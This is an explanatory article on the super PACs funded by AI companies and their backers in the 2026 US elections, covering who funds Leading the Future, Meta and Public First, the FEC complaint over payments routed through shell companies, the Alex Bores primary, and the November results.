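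National AI rules could be strict or lenient, and Leading the Future's backers have shown that they prefer lenient ones. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It passed the House but failed in the Senate after members of both parties objected. The proposal would have blocked state rules without putting national ones in their place, which suggests that its supporters objected to more than inconsistency between states.

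### Is it OpenAI's super PAC?

Opponents often describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's. Bleeding the Future, a campaign that asks politicians to refuse the network's money, says on its website that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the network.

OpenAI rejects this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, saying it has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and has no employee-funded PAC. It says the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs the network nor has a view into its operations. Federal records support the claim about super PACs, since a direct gift from the company would have to appear there. The records couldn't show a gift to Build American AI, although there is no evidence of one.

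The donor list also counts against the label. Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had together given more than $100 million, according to KION, a California television station. But those investors also own stakes in many other companies. The network's early supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Perplexity, whose AI search product competes with ChatGPT. They share an interest in light regulation that isn't specific to OpenAI.

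The best evidence of a closer tie between OpenAI and Leading the Future is the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He advised on creating Leading the Future and its affiliates, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto to help lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when Transformer asked. That doesn't confirm it, but OpenAI could easily have denied it if it had no connection to the choice. Brockman has also described his political giving as serving OpenAI's mission, which makes it even harder to separate him from the company.

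OpenAI's employees evidently thought the company's reputation was at stake. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the pressure on Brockman before he dropped the second gift. In the second quarter of 2026, staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together gave more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC, which is on the opposing side.

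In a May 2026 Times story, Schleifer carefully described Leading the Future as "aligned with OpenAI" and Public First as "allied with Anthropic", which the evidence supports. The technology blog Pixel Envy quotes the story in *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. Schleifer also called the groups' fight "effectively a proxy war" between the two companies, which is a little too symmetrical. Anthropic has given company money to Public First's nonprofit, but OpenAI has made no traceable donation to Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz, which would want lenient rules regardless of OpenAI, has given Leading the Future more than the Brockmans have. Pixel Envy considers the distinction between personal and company involvement "wafer-thin" at this level. That is a fair view when judging OpenAI's influence, but the Brockmans' donations don't make the company a donor.

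### Meta's $65 million for state races

Meta's role is clearer because the company itself pays. In 2022 Schleifer said that tech donors generally don't care much about tech policy, but he named Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as an exception, and Meta's spending supports his view of Zuckerberg.

Meta set up two groups in 2025. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California works in Meta's home state. The American Technology Excellence Project, run by the Republican operative Brian Baker and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions, works in other states. Meta described the California group as part of its continuing support for candidates who champion technology and AI, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. California was about to have an open race for governor because Gavin Newsom could not run again.

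Meta's stated reasons were that states were producing too many burdensome AI bills, that the country needed to keep its lead in technology, and that parents should control how their children use AI. The timing of the last reason was awkward because leaked documents had recently shown that Meta allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" chats with children, and a California bill on companion chatbots was awaiting a decision. Giving parents more control may well be a good idea, but it also leaves families with work that a law might require Meta to do.

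In February 2026, Schleifer and his Times colleague Matt Zdun reported that Meta was starting to spend $65 million on state politicians, first in Texas and Illinois. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) had already reported the total on February 2. Schleifer and Zdun added that the money next went through two new groups: Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Leading the Future uses the same division by party.

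The $65 million consists of $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for the California group. The American Technology Excellence Project funds the two new groups out of its $45 million, so they don't add to the total. If it sent each of them $5 million, for example, the four groups would report combined receipts of $75 million, but Meta would still have paid $65 million. Meta also gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee outside its own groups, which brings its total to $70 million.

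Meta's $65 million is a large sum for state politics. Schleifer once observed that $50,000 might decide a state legislative race, and at that price $65 million would cover 1,300 races. Meta will not have spread the money so evenly, and the figure measures its contributions to its groups rather than the groups' spending on voters.

Public Citizen counted $60 million in federal election spending by big tech and AI corporations, more than $56 million of which went to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. Meta's state spending alone exceeds that $60 million, so most of it can't be included in the count. Anyone who ranked companies by their federal giving would miss one of the industry's largest political efforts.

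### Who gets paid

A super PAC must also report whom it pays, but Leading the Future's filings are much less informative on this point. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Sledge's October 2026 analysis for The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered ad production, airtime, consulting and much else.

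Campaign Legal Center (2026) had complained to the Federal Election Commission about the arrangement in May, alleging that the two super PACs were unlawfully hiding the real recipients. Lantern had by then received 96.8% of Think Big's spending, and Summit Ridge 94.4% of American Mission's, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began. Their official addresses were mail centers, Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported. The payments grew from about $10.5 million in the complaint to $38.7 million by late October.

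Two new firms with no known staff could have done all this work, but it is much more likely that they hired established vendors. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that those vendors might not want the public to know they worked for the network. Their names would help the public check whether any consultant works for both a super PAC and a candidate, and so could help them get around the ban on coordination. The names would also show whether any of the money goes to firms with ties to the people who run the network.

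Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. No authority has ruled otherwise, and as of late October the Federal Election Commission didn't have enough members to act on the complaint.

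## Confidential sources and election results: Anthropic, Public First and the Bores race

In November 2025, three months after Leading the Future launched, Schleifer reported in the Times that its opponents were preparing to counter it. Four unnamed people confirmed a plan to raise $50 million, which no filing could have shown yet.

If the four were close to the plan, they had a reason to want it in the paper. A politician who favored AI rules would feel safer knowing somebody had $50 million to defend her, and Leading the Future might hesitate to attack her.

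The number proved fairly accurate. The new network, Public First, publicly announced a goal of raising at least $50 million, according to a news report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* described the network as "pledging $50 million", which sounds firmer than a goal. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) reported that the network had raised at least that much by April 2026. But outsiders can't confirm the total because most of the money went to a nonprofit that doesn't publish its donors.

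### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded that nonprofit, Public First Action. The group, a 501(c)(4), finances three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for candidates of either party.

The group says it wants safety standards and transparency rules for AI, and it wants states to remain free to set their own. But in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Carson said federal preemption would be natural if Washington came up with a comprehensive approach. Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework, so much of the dispute is about how strict a national law should be before it overrides the states.

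Schleifer's second story came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, gave Public First Action $20 million. The main fact in this story was on the record because Anthropic announced the gift. Anthropic was not legally required to disclose it, and most of the group's other donors have not disclosed theirs.

By late June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had added nothing to its first gift by then, according to a source in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That leaves about $60 million from other donors. Some gave directly to the super PACs, which must disclose their donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

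Anthropic has since doubled its contribution to $40 million, according to Koltai. The company barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections, but the gift probably still made more election spending possible. If Anthropic covers polling, staff and ads about policy, other donors' money can go to candidates. The gift also helps the group stay within the tax limit on campaigning by nonprofits. If that limit is half of spending, $40 million of non-election spending would let the group spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections.

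Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted the irony of this arrangement, since Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. By then, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The transfers Koltai later counted total $24.3 million. Cohen told Transformer that the structure "seems pretty standard", which is true, but under it voters know less about who funds Public First's ads than about who funds Leading the Future's. Leading the Future is more secretive about which firms it pays, though.

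### "This Is a War"

Schleifer's Times story of May 30, 2026, *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War*, described how badly the two networks got along. One refused to work with the other even when both nominally supported the same candidate, and one pressed members of Congress to keep their distance from the other. The story, which also carried the words "This Is a War", described canceled ad purchases, bruised egos and "fearful candidates ducking for cover".

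Almost none of this would appear in a federal filing. A canceled ad purchase might appear in the public files broadcasters keep on political advertising, but a private warning to a member of Congress usually leaves no record. Readers have to trust Schleifer's sources here, even though people involved in a feud are not neutral about it.

The story's money figures are easier to check. The two networks had spent nearly $24 million and promised more than $100 million more, according to the passage excerpted in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms* (Goddard, 2026). The first figure fits later records, in which CNBC found that the networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June.

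The promise looks much weaker. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, puts spending by all AI-focused super PACs for or against federal candidates at $72.3 million as of November 6. Even if the two networks had spent all of that, they would have added only about $48 million after the May story, less than half of what they promised. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. The promise may also have included state races or ads about policy, which the total leaves out. Still, anyone who expected the full $100 million to go to congressional races would have been badly misled.

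### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

The most expensive fight between the networks was over Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan who had spent nearly a decade in the tech industry. Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then ran for Congress in the state's 12th District.

The law applies to large developers of the most capable AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

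Bores had wanted a stricter version. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. CNBC reported that Leading the Future supported the final law but kept opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled hearing on November 16, 2025, that the network had made him its top enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, the network said it would spend at least $10 million. Bores wrote that its founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Bores is not a neutral source, but Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a tech trade group, interpreted the spending in much the same way. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27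 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. That would explain why the network targeted Bores even though it had come to accept his law.

The attacks weren't all about AI. In May, The Washington Post ran an article called "It's called winning" on why a tech industry super PAC was running ads about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The ads tied Bores to ICE through his old job at Palantir, which works for the agency. Bores has said he left over that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed Leading the Future, so the ads seem meant to hurt Bores with Manhattan Democrats rather than to express what the network's donors believe.

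Public First Action began backing Bores in February 2026 (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*). The Public First and Leading the Future networks eventually spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Sledge, more than 40% of their total spending on congressional primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of that, which leaves roughly $13 million for Public First's side.

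Rogelberg gives a higher total of $27 million, including $19 million supporting Bores. Her count covers pro-safety super PACs in general, and Bores had help from outside the Public First network. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, financed a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. Another group, Dream NYC, drew on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Transformer noted that a watchdog raised the possibility of illegal coordination because of the group's close ties to the Bores campaign.

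Bores lost the primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He then promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future had therefore defeated Bores, whom it wanted to punish, but not his policy. Public First had spent about as much as Bankman-Fried spent on Carrick Flynn in Oregon four years earlier, and its candidate also lost.

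Schleifer's May story helps explain the hostility around this race, but other journalists reported the spending figures, how Hochul weakened the bill, and Lasher's win.

### Are these rival fortunes?

Schleifer's May story describes a "proxy war" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Other accounts have presented the conflict as one between the AI industry and effective altruism (EA). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the movement is not "similarly funded" to the industry, and that calling Public First an EA project serves its opponents.

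Brundage is right about the money if the movement is compared with the industry. Even Moskovitz's $25 billion fortune is less than half of Meta's 2024 profit, and Meta's spending on state politics is separate from both networks.

A much fairer comparison is between the two campaign operations. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million. Public First's $80 million in June, plus Anthropic's second gift, comes to about $100 million. But the safety side spent more on candidates. Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from those aligned with the industry. The larger figure includes groups outside Public First, some funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

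Brundage's other objection is partly political. Calling Public First an EA project makes it easy to dismiss its policies by association with Bankman-Fried. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its backers. Fortune (2025) traced the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a moratorium and found that much of their money comes from a few donors. Those donors are real, but that doesn't mean they created the public's distrust.

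The label has some basis, since Transformer found that the named donors to Public First's super PACs included people linked to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. But the largest known donor is an AI company, and most of the nonprofit's other donors are unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from effective altruists.

Campaign Legal Center counts both camps' donors together and sees them all as buying influence over their own regulation. That is a reasonable complaint about campaign finance, but it leaves out too much about AI policy, because the donors spent money seeking opposite outcomes in the Bores race and disagree about what states may do.

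### What happened in November

By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, by CNBC's count, and so had every candidate Public First backed except Bores. Most would probably have won anyway because, as Kovacevich pointed out, AI groups usually support incumbents, who seldom lose.

ArcaMax reported, however, that in some races the AI groups spent more than the candidates they were supporting, and that one opponent said he couldn't compete. Spending on that scale could plausibly decide a low-turnout primary.

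The networks were more careful in the general election. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The ads are consistent with that explanation. Koltai found that they often didn't mention AI, and Public First's super PACs, like Leading the Future's, praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. A vote for a candidate promoted this way is therefore weak evidence of what the voter thinks of AI policy.

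Leading the Future's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quoted Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Gage lists the outcomes for both networks, and these are the ones she names:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
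|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

The candidates' parties predict 12 of these 13 results across both networks. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night. In Florida's 25th District, the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats, which would improve its record but would be weak evidence of its influence.

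This makes it hard to fully accept the claim in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published by Transformer the morning after the election, that the industry's groups fell flat while the safety groups "won big". The claim is fair to Leading the Future, which lost the competitive races it cared about most. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) similarly found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losers. But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. Two other groups that want tougher AI rules, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had a clean record, as all 11 candidates they targeted lost. Most of those candidates were Republicans, though, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

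Voters may also have been turning against the AI industry already, in which case its candidates could have lost, and its critics won, without much help from either network. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Local ballot measures went against data centers 40 times out of 41. Hashim nevertheless thought that AI hadn't decided most people's votes.

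To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it. The Bores race shows how difficult that is. Leading the Future's attack presumably lost him some votes, but it also made him famous and brought in millions of dollars to defend him. The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's method had already failed for AI. Bores lost the next day, but that doesn't refute her, because he might have done worse if nobody had attacked him.

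The effect on other politicians is even harder to measure, because a candidate who drops AI from her speeches rarely explains why. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after these results. If they do, Leading the Future's losses could change AI policy even if its ads never swayed enough voters to decide a race.
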